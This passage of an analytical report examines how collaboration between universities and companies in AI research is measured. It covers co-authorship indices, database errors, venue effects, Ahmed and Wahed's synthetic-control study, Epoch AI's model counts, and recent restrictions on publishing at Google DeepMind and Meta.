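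They conclude that collaboration between universities and companies is "suppressed", and suggest that the boom in generative AI may be reinforcing the divide. The index is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. A value of one would mean that researchers were as likely to write with a stranger at another organisation as with their supervisor or a close colleague. People mostly write papers with those they work with, so almost any way of dividing researchers by employer would give a value below one, as would dividing them by country or university.

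The level of the index also depends on the assumed share of academics among joint papers' authors. Maganur and Kejriwal assumed that half were academics. Based on their tables, this means that about 72% of all authors were academics and that the expected joint share for a five-author paper is about 80%. If three quarters of joint papers' authors were academics, the overall share of academics would be about 80% and the expected joint share 67%, as in the example. The index would then be about a fifth higher with no change in who worked with whom.

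The trend is more informative because the assumption is the same every year. The overall index showed no sustained rise. Within the category, Maganur and Kejriwal found no significant trend in computational linguistics or machine learning, and a modest rise in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. This is weak evidence against the idea that the boom has brought companies and universities closer, but it isn't evidence that they have moved apart.

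The index can stay flat while joint papers become more common, because the expected joint share rises with team size. If 80% of authors are academics, the expected share is 59% for papers with four authors and 74% for papers with six. If every team grew from four people to six, joint papers would have to become a quarter more common to keep the index level. This standard is debatable, because a university group that adds two more of its own students to a paper has not turned down a company partner.

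### Missing affiliations and mismatched names

Most large counts of joint papers rely on databases that were not built for the purpose and record conferences poorly. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) found many names of computer science conferences and journals missing or mixed up in OpenAlex. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which also uses OpenAlex, could not assign a country to 39.3% of AI publications from 2024. It attributes a sharp rise in that figure to probable changes in OpenAlex's data.

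Paid databases such as Scopus have this problem too. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) checked disputed records against the published articles and found mistakes in both databases. In one case, OpenAlex listed a University of Antwerp researcher at an institute in Minsk.

Missing affiliations tend to lower the measured share of joint papers. If a database loses one affiliation in ten at random, a paper by one university and one company will look joint only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), because both affiliations must be recorded. A paper by two universities will still look academic-only if one of them is missing. If the gaps grow from year to year, the joint share can appear to fall when it hasn't.

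Some researchers identify authors' employers from the papers themselves instead of from databases. Yamauchi and Katsurai downloaded 20,549 papers from the AAAI and IJCAI conferences because the databases left them out or recorded them badly. Software extracted 25,581 different descriptions of employers, many of which referred to the same place, such as two ways of writing the name of Berkeley's computer science department. A matching program linked 22,408 of the descriptions to 2,648 institutions in a public register and found no match for the other 3,173.

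Yamauchi and Katsurai then had to decide which institutions were companies. They used the register for the names it contained. For the others, they combined a list of known institutions and keywords, the web addresses returned by a Google search, and a statistical model trained on the register. When these methods disagreed, people looked up the institution, which took about 35 hours for 1,842 names. The keyword method alone would have made some mistakes. For example, it treated any unlisted name containing "Academ" as academic, and Alibaba's research arm is called the DAMO Academy.

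Their final count was 1,919 joint papers, or 9.3% of the total. Adding the company-only papers brings the share with any company author to 10.7%. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a company collaboration rate of around 25% for a group of AI conferences that includes IJCAI. The two studies cover somewhat different papers and years, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The way they extracted and classified employers is a more plausible cause. Levels from different studies are therefore not comparable, so joining one study's early years to another's later ones cannot show whether the rate declined.

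Studies also differ in how they classify institutions that are neither companies nor universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted every institution that was not a company as academic, including hospitals, government bodies and non-profits. Under that rule, a paper by Google and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, is a joint paper even if no university took part. The AI Index puts non-profits and government in their own categories.

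Some researchers discard papers with missing or garbled affiliations. Bosten and Kleinberg left out 3,687 such papers, out of about 67,000. This introduces little bias if those papers resemble the rest, but Maganur and Kejriwal's hand-checked samples show that they may not. In 2021 joint papers were less common among the unclassified papers than among the classified ones, and in 2025 they may have been more common.

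### Choice of venue

Companies' measured share of papers depends as much on which publications a study covers as on how it counts them. According to the AI Index, companies accounted for 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, excluding those of unknown affiliation. The figure covers about 258,000 English-language publications, nearly half of them in journals. Companies have a far larger share at the leading conferences. Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on 35% of papers at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing, compared with 18% at workshops, which are smaller meetings that usually accept less finished work.

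Part of the gap between 11.5% and 35% comes from the counting rule. The AI Index's shares for universities, companies, governments and others add up to 100%. Shares of papers with at least one author from a sector add up to more, because joint papers count once for each sector. In 2024, 92% of the classified preprints had an academic author and 36% had a company author, a total of 128%. If both shares are scaled down so that they add up to 100%, the company share is 28%, still well over twice the AI Index's.

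The share of joint papers varies by venue because companies choose where to send their work, and an article in a minor journal does little for their recruiting or reputation. Universities also produce many theses, applied studies and journal articles that companies have no reason to join. Companies therefore look marginal when a count includes all of these, but dominant when it covers only the most selective conferences.

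A change in the mix of venues can create a trend even if the share of papers with a company author stays the same at each venue. Suppose that share is 35% at a leading conference and 18% at workshops. If the conference supplies 60% of the papers and the workshops supply the rest, the overall share is 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 18%, or 28.2%. If the conference later supplies only 40%, the overall share falls to 24.8%. This drop of 3.4 points is almost the same as the fall in the joint share of classified preprints.

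This could easily have happened on arXiv, where anyone with a basic endorsement can post a paper and the number of papers in the category grew more than 3.5-fold in four years. Counting each conference separately avoids the problem as long as the conference doesn't change, but several came to accept many times more papers than they had a decade earlier.

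## Joint papers at major conferences since 2012

Joint papers at the leading AI conferences multiplied between 2012 and about 2020. Over that period, much more of the growth in company papers came from work written with universities than from work companies wrote alone. Since about 2021, papers with a company author have made up a smaller share at several of these conferences, though not at the main ones on language processing. The evidence for the growth is much stronger than the evidence about why the share later fell.

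### A comparison with the rest of computer science

Ahmed and Wahed compared AI conferences with other computer science conferences to separate the effect of deep learning from any rise in corporate publishing across computer science after 2012. They started with 63 conferences that CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments, treats as the most prestigious in their areas. They removed any year in which a conference had fewer than 25 papers on record, and one conference whose record before 2012 was too short. This left 171,394 papers from 57 conferences between 2000 and 2019.

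Ten of the 57 were AI conferences:

- AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI in general
- NeurIPS, ICML and KDD, on machine learning and data mining
- ACL and EMNLP, on language processing
- CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, on computer vision

The other 47 covered subjects such as mobile computing, algorithms and human-computer interaction. ICLR, now one of the largest machine-learning conferences, is missing because it began only in 2013.

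Ahmed and Wahed used synthetic control, which combines unaffected cases to estimate what would have happened to the affected ones otherwise.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference | 20 | 24 | 22 | 60 |
| Non-AI conference A | 10 | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Non-AI conference B | 30 | 34 | 32 | 36 |
| Average of A and B | 20 | 24 | 22 | 28 |

The average of A and B matches the AI conference exactly up to 2011, although neither resembles it alone. The average is therefore a reasonable guess at how many joint papers the AI conference would have had later without deep learning. The guess for 2015 is 28 and the true number is 60, so the estimated effect of deep learning is 32 joint papers.

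Real conferences never match this neatly, so Ahmed and Wahed used a more flexible version, the generalized synthetic control method. For conference i in year t, it predicts the number of papers without deep learning as

prediction = β·xᵢₜ + λᵢ·fₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the conference's total number of papers, αᵢ is its usual level, and ηₜ covers changes that affected every conference that year. The term fₜ represents hidden trends in the data, and λᵢ measures how strongly conference i follows each one. The program estimates β, ηₜ and fₜ from the 47 non-AI conferences, then estimates αᵢ and λᵢ from each AI conference's record up to 2011 and extends the prediction to 2019.

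The estimated effect is the actual number minus the predicted number, averaged over the ten AI conferences and the years from 2012 to 2019. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in the autumn of 2012, after researchers had written most of that year's conference papers, so including 2012 probably lowers the average slightly.

### Growth in joint and company-only papers

The average AI conference had about 41 more joint papers and about 8 more company-only papers a year than predicted. The average conference in the whole dataset had 28 joint papers and 9 company-only papers a year. About five in six of the extra company papers had a university co-author, compared with three in four of all company papers in the dataset. Up to 2019, companies' growing interest in AI brought them closer to universities, at least as measured by co-authorship.

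For the 46 technology companies on the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, the gap was small until 2014 and grew quickly from 2016. It averaged 44 papers per conference per year over the whole period but reached about 180 by 2019.

Large companies outside the technology sector showed no detectable change. Companies not on the Fortune list gained about 16 papers, which Ahmed and Wahed attribute to technology companies such as Baidu, Nvidia, Uber and SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company. When they left out the ten largest technology companies, the estimate for all companies fell from 47 extra papers to 20. Microsoft had 3,302 papers at the AI conferences between 2000 and 2019, more than the 3,173 from all of America's historically Black colleges and four-year Hispanic-serving institutions combined.

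### Which universities gained and lost

Ahmed and Wahed grouped universities by their QS World University Rankings. The first two columns of estimates below show papers per AI conference per year compared with the prediction. The last column gives each group's average output across all 57 conferences.

| Universities by rank | All papers | Joint papers with companies | Average papers per conference per year |
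|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | +40 | +26 | 67 |
| 51–100 | +4 (not distinguishable from zero) | +8 | 35 |
| 101–200 | 0 | not estimated | 32 |
| 201–300 | −14 | not estimated | 20 |
| 301–500 | −6 | +4 | 22 |

The top 50 universities gained more than six times as many joint papers as those ranked 301 to 500, although the lower group has four times as many members. On average, a top-50 university therefore gained about 25 times as many. Differences in size and research activity explain only part of this, since the top 50 as a group write about three times as many papers as the lower group. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that companies supplied computing power and data while the top universities supplied people who knew how to train deep networks.

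They also conclude that companies and elite universities have crowded out universities ranked below 200. The estimates for ranks 201 to 300 are almost the same with the 2011 edition of the rankings, which the rise of deep learning could not have influenced, and with a different list from *US News & World Report*. The estimate for ranks 301 to 500 is less certain, because with the *US News* list the shortfall is 4 papers and could be due to chance.

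"Crowding out" overstates what these numbers show. The lower-ranked universities published fewer papers than predicted, but not necessarily fewer than before. AI conferences also did not have a fixed number of places. According to Coakley and colleagues, NeurIPS published 411 papers in 2014 and 1,428 in 2019. Institutions outside the top 500 could have taken up much of the new space.

Universities ranked 201 to 300 fell further behind than those ranked 301 to 500. If the losses came from a lack of money for computers, one would expect them to grow steadily as rank falls.

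Universities ranked 301 to 500 published about 6 fewer papers than predicted overall, but about 4 more than predicted with companies. Their papers without a company author must therefore have fallen short by roughly 10. The two estimates come from separate calculations, so this figure is approximate, but it suggests that working with companies reduced the loss for the universities that did so.

### Weak points in the design

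The method assumes that deep learning did not affect the other 47 conferences, but it may have. A company that moves its researchers from databases to AI publishes less at database conferences, which lowers the prediction and makes the estimated effect on AI too large. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that their estimates for companies in the later years may be too high for this reason.

Deep learning also spread to other subjects. Google, for example, described its first AI chip at a computer-architecture conference in 2017. Such papers raise the prediction, which makes the effect look too small. The share of papers with a company author stayed fairly level at most non-AI conferences, so either both problems were small or they roughly cancelled out.

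A second problem is that the prediction includes each conference's total number of papers. Deep learning is a large part of the reason AI conferences grew, so the total is itself a result of the change under study. At the non-AI conferences, each additional paper was associated with 0.123 additional joint papers. NeurIPS grew by about 1,000 papers between 2014 and 2019, so the method would attribute about 123 of its new joint papers to conference size and leave them out of the effect. If deep learning caused that growth, the estimate of 41 understates how many joint papers deep learning produced.

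The same calculation can also show an effect when the share of joint papers has not changed. Suppose 15% of a conference's papers are joint, which is close to the average in the data, and the conference grows by 1,000 papers with no change in that share. It gains 150 joint papers, but the calculation predicts 123 and would attribute the other 27 to deep learning. Few conferences grew that much before 2019, so the error is probably well below 27 papers for most of them. Still, an effect on the number of joint papers does not show an effect on their share.

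Ahmed and Wahed checked their method with two placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. First, they treated two software-engineering conferences as if deep learning had transformed them in 2012. The number of papers from large technology companies stayed close to the prediction, and other non-AI subjects gave similar results. Second, they moved the assumed date of the change at AI conferences to 2009. They found no significant gap from the prediction during 2009–2011 (p = 0.34), so AI conferences had probably not begun to diverge from it before AlexNet.

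The placebo tests are good evidence that something specific to AI happened after 2012, but they do little to answer the two objections above. If companies had pulled researchers out of all other subjects at about the same rate, every non-AI conference would have declined together, and the software-engineering test would still have shown no gap. That test also provides little evidence about the effect of rapid growth, since software-engineering conferences did not grow the way NeurIPS did.

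Ahmed and Wahed's evidence that computing power caused the change is weaker. They measured computing power with OpenAI's yearly estimates of the training compute behind the best-known AI models. After 2012, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with 29 more company papers per conference per year, but only 4 more from top-50 universities. The measure rose about three-trillion-fold between 2000 and 2019, with almost all of the increase in the last few years. Anything else that rose sharply at the same time, such as companies' hiring of AI researchers, would produce a similar result.

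### The share of papers with a company author

Measuring joint papers as a share of all papers, rather than counting them, adjusts for conference size. The MIT study that Eastwood describes found that papers with at least one company author, including company-only papers, rose from 22% of the total at leading AI conferences in 2000 to 38% in 2020. If between 75% and 90% of these papers also had a university author, as in the conference studies that count joint and company-only papers separately, the joint share in 2020 was between 28% and 34%.

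Ahmed and Wahed's yearly figures show a similar pattern, with companies' share rising at all ten AI conferences after 2012.

### AAAI and IJCAI from 2010 to 2023

Yamauchi and Katsurai's study covers only AAAI and IJCAI, but it counts joint and company-only papers separately and includes data from after the joint share peaked. The partner rate was 87%. The joint share was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose from 2018 to a peak in about 2020 or 2021, and then fell through 2023, when the data end. The late rise fits Ahmed and Wahed's finding that most of the growth came several years after AlexNet.

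Since 2012, about 80% of joint papers have had a first author from a university. In 2010, when there were few joint papers, half had a first author from a company. In AI, the first author has usually done most of the work and the writing.

Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude that universities lead these collaborations. Universities may lead the writing, but a first author listed under a university may be an intern working on a company researcher's problem. Counting first authors does not show who chose the topic or paid for the computers.

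Yamauchi and Katsurai also tested whether joint papers differ in content from papers without a company author. They trained SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, to tell the two apart from their abstracts. On equal numbers of each, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. Joint papers therefore seem similar in content to the others, though abstracts may not show differences in data or experiment scale.

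### Chinese and American partnerships

Eight of the ten universities with the most joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI were Chinese. The other two were Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Carnegie Mellon, which had 119 papers.

| Company | Joint papers | University | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia | 612 | Zhejiang University | 321 |
| Alibaba | 544 | Tsinghua University | 303 |
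| Microsoft and its other labs | 407 | Peking University | 265 |
| Tencent | 203 | University of Science and Technology of China | 234 |
| Meta | 98 | University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 207 |

The company at the top of the table is American, but the lab is in Beijing, as are its closest partners, Tsinghua and Peking. Alibaba worked most often with Zhejiang University, and both are based in Hangzhou. Google had only 57 joint papers and Meta 98, and neither had more than five with any one university. Yamauchi and Katsurai cite an older comparison, based on journal articles from 2009 to 2012, that found more collaboration between universities and companies in the United States than in China.

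American companies are more prominent at other conferences. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* counts papers with a company author at 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. Google's research arm came first in computer vision, with 950 papers, in language processing, with 808, and in machine learning, where no Chinese company reached the top 15. Alibaba led at AAAI and IJCAI and at the conferences on the web and information retrieval (search). The Chinese lead that Yamauchi and Katsurai found therefore reflects their choice of conferences as well as real growth in Chinese partnerships.

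A single company can also move the trend. Alibaba had 90 joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI in 2019, 137 in 2021 and only 61 in 2023. From 2021 to 2023, Microsoft Research Asia rose from 79 to 101 and Tencent from at most 42 to 54. Coakley and colleagues count about 2,200 papers at the two conferences combined in each of those two years, so Alibaba's drop of 76 papers equals more than three percentage points of the joint share, which averaged 9.3% over the whole period. Yamauchi and Katsurai do not explain the drop.

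### Differences between subfields

In the subfield comparison, company participation varied widely. At SIGIR and WWW, which cover information retrieval and the web, between 40% and 60% of papers had a company author in every five-year period since 2000. At AAAI and IJCAI, the figure was around 25%. Company involvement in computer vision rose quickly in 2020–2024, while at the machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) it dropped to 11.4%.

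The study calls its measure "industry collaboration", but these percentages count every paper with at least one company author, including company-only papers, so they are not shares of joint papers. The study identifies companies by searching authors' affiliations for 171 keywords, including "tech" and "inc". If the search matches parts of words, it also counts every institute of technology and Princeton as companies. This could help explain why the study's figure for AAAI and IJCAI is more than twice Yamauchi and Katsurai's 10.7%.

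The machine-learning figure is the least reliable. The study includes 23,135 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2000 and mid-2024. Coakley and colleagues collected more than 30,000 from the same three conferences between 2014 and mid-2024 alone. At least 7,000 papers are therefore missing from the study, probably because it searched by DOI, a permanent identifier that many machine-learning papers lack.

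The study is also missing some affiliations. It lists no institution for the first author of the paper on BERT, a well-known language model from Google. If Google's papers are more likely than others to lack affiliations, the study's figure for the company share will be too low.

The study suggests that companies shifted their joint work towards large language models and built their own research teams, which reduced direct collaboration. The growth of in-house teams does not fit the measure well, because a company that stopped writing with universities but kept publishing alone would leave the percentage unchanged. The 11.4% could reflect a real fall, missing data or both, so it is too uncertain to show how far companies have withdrawn from machine-learning conferences.

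Bosten and Kleinberg found that fewer than a quarter of language processing papers had a company author in each year from 2002 to 2018. The share then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. The growth came mainly from the two most prestigious conferences, EMNLP and ACL. Most of the papers with a company author also had a university author.

### The fall since about 2021

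The best evidence of a wider fall comes from Coakley and colleagues, who studied NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI from 2014 to 2024. Among papers that report experiments, the share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then dropped noticeably, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. Their method for identifying company authors agreed with a human reader on 96% of 160 randomly chosen papers. They show the trend in a graph but don't give yearly percentages. Because most company papers at these conferences are joint, the share of joint papers almost certainly fell too.

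A rise in the number of academic-only papers could explain much of the change at the machine-learning conferences. According to the same study, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together published 4,376 papers in 2021 and 8,905 in 2024, so the number of papers with a company author would have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than about half. At AAAI and IJCAI, the total hardly changed from 2021 to 2023, so this explanation doesn't work there, and the number of joint papers fell.

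Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies held back more of their research as AI became profitable, and that what they still publish is close to academic work. They found that, from 2018, papers with a company author began to describe their methods more fully than papers with only academic authors. This is what one would expect if companies were publishing mainly what they were willing to share.

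Secrecy does not fully explain the fall. The share had stopped rising before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made language models so valuable. If companies were mainly protecting products, the share should have fallen most in language processing, where they had the most to protect, but Bosten and Kleinberg found almost no fall there. Companies may still keep their most valuable work on language models secret while publishing papers on tests, datasets and smaller models, and a count of papers cannot show whether they do.

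Companies may also have less use for conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with funding from large technology companies fell from 11% of the total at top AI conferences in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suggests that companies are moving to cheaper and faster ways of publishing. A company can post a paper on its own site or on arXiv in a day instead of waiting months for peer review. The number of joint papers on arXiv nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025, which fits this explanation, but academic-only and company-only papers grew just as quickly. The conference figures also measure funding rather than authorship.

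ICLR's records could help separate these explanations because the conference posts rejected as well as accepted papers on OpenReview, a public website. If companies have lost interest in conferences or become more secretive, they should be submitting a smaller share of the papers. If their share of submissions has held steady while their share of accepted papers has dropped, their papers must be getting accepted less often relative to others. Comparing the numbers of joint, company-only and academic-only submissions each year would also show whether companies are submitting fewer papers or universities are submitting more.

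## Who builds the largest models, and how much of the work is published

Finding out who builds the largest models requires counting models, because the number of joint papers does not show it. In the early 2010s, university groups built most of the largest models, measured by the computing power they used. They now build very few, either alone or with a company.

### How Epoch AI classifies models

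Most counts of models use Epoch AI's database, which by late November 2026 covered more than 3,700 models going back to the 1950s. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it improved on the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, had historical significance or cost over a million dollars to train. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), a model needs to meet only one of these criteria. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also defines frontier models, which were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out, and large-scale models, which took at least 10²³ operations to train.

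Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration only if companies and universities each supplied at least 30% of the authors. The transformer paper had one university author out of eight (12.5%), so under this rule the model counts as industry work despite the joint authorship.

The rule also becomes harder to meet as teams grow. One student intern is enough on a team of three (33% of the authors) but not on a team of four (25%). One professor among 20 authors is 5%, and a team of 500 would need 150 academics. The number of papers that count as collaborations can therefore fall even if every team keeps its intern.

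Authors with two employers are also hard to classify. In an earlier description of the data, Our World in Data assigned authors by their primary affiliation, which would have placed Yann LeCun at Meta and not at New York University. Many recent models have no author list because the company announced them in a blog post. Epoch AI fills in the category automatically from the organisations it has on record for each model, so a university's help with such a model may go unrecorded. Epoch AI notes that its information depends on what companies and labs make public.

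### Models that used the most computing power

Besiroglu and colleagues analysed about 650 models from an earlier version of the database. They left out models that qualified only because they were widely used or ran in a prominent product, since companies have easier access to customers than universities do. They then picked out the quarter of models with the most training compute relative to others of their time.

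Academic labs built about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Company-only teams have dominated since 2017, building about 81% in 2022.

Collaborations have built about 20% of large models since 2012, compared with less than 10% in the early 2000s. The 20% must be an average, because it is too high for 2022. If company-only teams built 81% of large models that year and academic labs still built about 10%, collaborations could have built no more than about 9%. Their share may therefore have been falling before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

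Besiroglu and colleagues also counted 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022. Companies built 16 of them on their own, and universities built one. The other six were collaborations or came from other kinds of organisation, such as government labs, so collaborations made up at most 26% of this smaller group. With so few models, one or two more would change the percentage noticeably.

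Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that collaborations helped companies take the lead because academics often used them to move into industry. This fits the pattern described earlier, in which a joint project often ends with the student or professor taking a company job. Besiroglu and colleagues did not test the idea by tracking the people who worked on the models.

A university group without a company partner could still train a fairly large model if a government supplied the computers. The largest self-supervised model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model of protein sequences trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Its training used less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model. Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry. One of them, the Beijing Academy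 of Artificial Intelligence, receives government money and gives its researchers unusually generous funding and computing power.

The MIT study that Eastwood describes, published in *Science* in 2023, covered an even smaller group, the ten largest models of each year. Industry's share rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. These are three-year averages, so the second figure means that about 29 of 30 models came from industry. The study measured size by number of parameters, which is an imperfect guide to training compute because compute also depends on the amount of training data. This probably matters little because the gap was so wide. In 2021, image-recognition models from companies had on average 29 times as many parameters as those from universities.

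### The fall in joint models since 2023

More recent counts cover notable models of any size, including those that qualify through their cost or number of users, which favours companies. These counts therefore cannot extend the series from Besiroglu and colleagues, and a change from 20% in that series to 5% in the newer counts would not by itself show a fall.

Comparing Epoch AI's counts of notable models for 2023 and 2025 is a better test. Stanford HAI publishes these counts in its yearly AI Index, with the 2023 figures in the 2024 edition and the 2025 figures in the 2026 edition.

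| Who built the model | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 51 | 87 |
| Companies and universities together | 21 | 5 |
| Universities | 15 | 1 |

Another two models in 2025 came from other kinds of organisation. Collaborations therefore fell from about a quarter of notable models to about 5% in two years, a far steeper drop than any in the conference data. Most of the change came between 2023 and 2024, when industry's share rose from 60% to nearly 90%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

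The true fall may be smaller, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. The 2026 edition lists 119 notable models for 2023, about 30 more than the 2024 edition did, so the total for 2025 will probably grow too. The later additions may include more university work than the first count did, because a model that cost over a million dollars qualifies as notable immediately, while a cheaper one may need several years to collect enough citations. Partnerships also usually last longer than a year, so part of the sudden change may come from how models get onto the list.

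Epoch AI would have to add 16 joint models to its 2025 list to match the 2023 figure, which may itself have grown since 2024. The number of joint models almost certainly fell, though probably by less than three quarters.

Few universities still contribute to notable models. In 2025, Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four and the University of Illinois to three, while OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Stanford had 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025 and Carnegie Mellon had 25, among the most of any university, but neither is among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025.

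### Who held the best benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare models. The MIT study tracked what kind of team held the top score on 20 benchmarks, covering tasks such as recognising images, translating text and controlling robots. Before 2017, a company working alone or with a university held the top score 62% of the time. Since 2020, the figure has been 91%.

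Universities working without companies led 38% of the time in the earlier period and 9% in the later one. On a test of recognising a text's emotional tone, they led 77% of the time until 2017 and not at all from 2020.

The 91% includes every record that companies and universities set together, so in principle a university could have had a part in all of the records it counts. It is therefore not proof that companies have displaced universities, though it is often quoted as such. It does show that universities seldom set records without a company, which could have led to more partnership as easily as to less.

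### What companies leave out

Companies now disclose much less about their leading models than they did a few years ago. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four had fully open code. In 2020, about as many models had fully open code as had none released. Customers could use 45 of the 95 only through an API, which connects them to the model on the company's servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

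Company teams were already less open about their code than academic ones before ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues took 94 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that introduced new models and recorded whether the authors had released the code. They estimated the equation

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant − 1.52 × c + other terms

where p is the probability that a paper's authors released the code and c is the share of its authors who worked for companies. The other terms account for the number of authors and for the year, since releasing code became more common over the period. The quantity p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of release.

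All-academic teams released their code 81.4% of the time, which gives odds of about 4.4. For an all-company team, the equation multiplies those odds by e^(−1.52), or 0.22, which gives odds of 0.96 and a probability of about 49%. Company teams were therefore about 32 percentage points less likely to release their code. The sample is small, and with a standard error of 0.719, the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 62 points.

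This seems to conflict with the finding of Coakley and colleagues that, from 2018, company papers began to describe their methods more fully than academic ones, but the two studies compared different things. Coakley and colleagues looked for seven kinds of information in papers from five conferences, and most of their company papers had academic co-authors. Besiroglu and colleagues compared teams of only company researchers with teams that had none. A joint team may well be more open than a company working alone, because its academic members want others to use and cite the work.

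Academics may also be sharing less. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to check machine-learning research, tracked the share of accepted papers with public code at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share rose for several years, then dropped markedly at all five in 2025, though at CVPR and ICLR the decline began in 2023. Companies have authors on only a minority of the papers at these conferences, so they are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

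### How secrecy reduces the number of joint papers

An academic can work closely with a company without publishing a joint paper, because the company decides whether to publish. Suppose a company runs 100 research projects a year, 80 of them with academics, and publishes three quarters of each kind, which makes 60 joint papers and 15 company-only papers. If it later publishes only half of each kind, the numbers fall to 40 and 10, even though it works with academics as much as before.

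Suppose companies publish 75 papers in one year, 60 of them with university co-authors, and 50 in a later year, 40 of them with university co-authors. The partner rate, which is the share of company papers with a university co-author, is 80% in both years. If universities also publish 200 papers of their own each year, the joint share of all papers falls from 22% (60 of 275) to 16% (40 of 250). A falling joint share with a steady partner rate could therefore mean that companies are keeping more of their work secret, or that universities are publishing more by themselves.

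Secrecy can also discourage collaboration. A student on a three- or four-month internship may wait longer than that for permission to publish, and could miss a conference deadline. Students who know this can choose another company or a less sensitive topic. Professors who want to run experiments on a company's best model may get access only through the API, which lets them test the model's answers but not see how the company trained it. They can publish their findings without a company co-author.

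*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* points out that Meta released its report on the first LLaMA model only as a preprint and that OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. Counts of conference papers miss such reports. The reports also offer little opportunity for university co-authorship, since they describe a company's product and usually list its staff as authors.

### Companies in the most-cited papers

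Company-only papers have become rarer among the most influential work. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications that Stanford HAI lists for each year, companies alone wrote 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024. Universities alone wrote more than any other group in every year.

Stanford HAI counts joint papers separately, so the fall in company-only papers from 19 to six does not directly measure partnership, but its list of organisations gives some idea of how many joint papers there were. Google had seven papers in the 2024 list, one more than the total number of company-only papers, so at least one of Google's had an author from outside industry. Microsoft had five. Unless Google and Microsoft wrote some of these papers together, at least six of their 12 had such an author. Companies were still contributing to highly cited research in 2024, and much of their contribution came from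 work with others.

Papers collect citations over several years, so the top 100 from 2024 will change more than the top 100 from 2021. Papers compete only with others from the same year, so this delay puts companies at a disadvantage only if their papers catch on more slowly than those from universities. The database behind the ranking may also miss reports that companies publish only on their own sites, including very influential ones.

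### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023. On 1 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the combined lab had made it harder for staff to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

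*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises a report that DeepMind researchers now needed several approvals to publish, and that some papers had to wait six months. The delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

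DeepMind restricted publication because of competition. Investors worried that Google had lost its lead to OpenAI, which had built ChatGPT on Google's published transformer. DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that its teams could still publish under the new policies. The six-month delay applies only to generative AI work and is short compared with how long a patent or trade secret can last. But deep learning moves quickly, and a rival may publish the same idea in that time, leaving DeepMind's researchers with little credit. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, argued that the restrictions would stifle innovation in the field.

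Seven people's accounts are good evidence that the rules changed, but they cannot show how many papers the rules stopped or how many of those had university co-authors.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer explains how it built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). British lawmakers called this a breach of trust, because Google had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks.

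The lab's position inside Google changed again in August 2026, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running it day to day and became its chair. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) reported new concerns that Google was taking away DeepMind's autonomy. In November, some of the lab's researchers asked to be allowed to discuss AI risks publicly despite their non-disclosure agreements, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

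### Meta's cuts and LeCun's departure

Meta's research lab FAIR had been one of the more open corporate labs. In 2025, Meta added a step that its researchers had to complete before publishing. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that some researchers were unhappy about the change.

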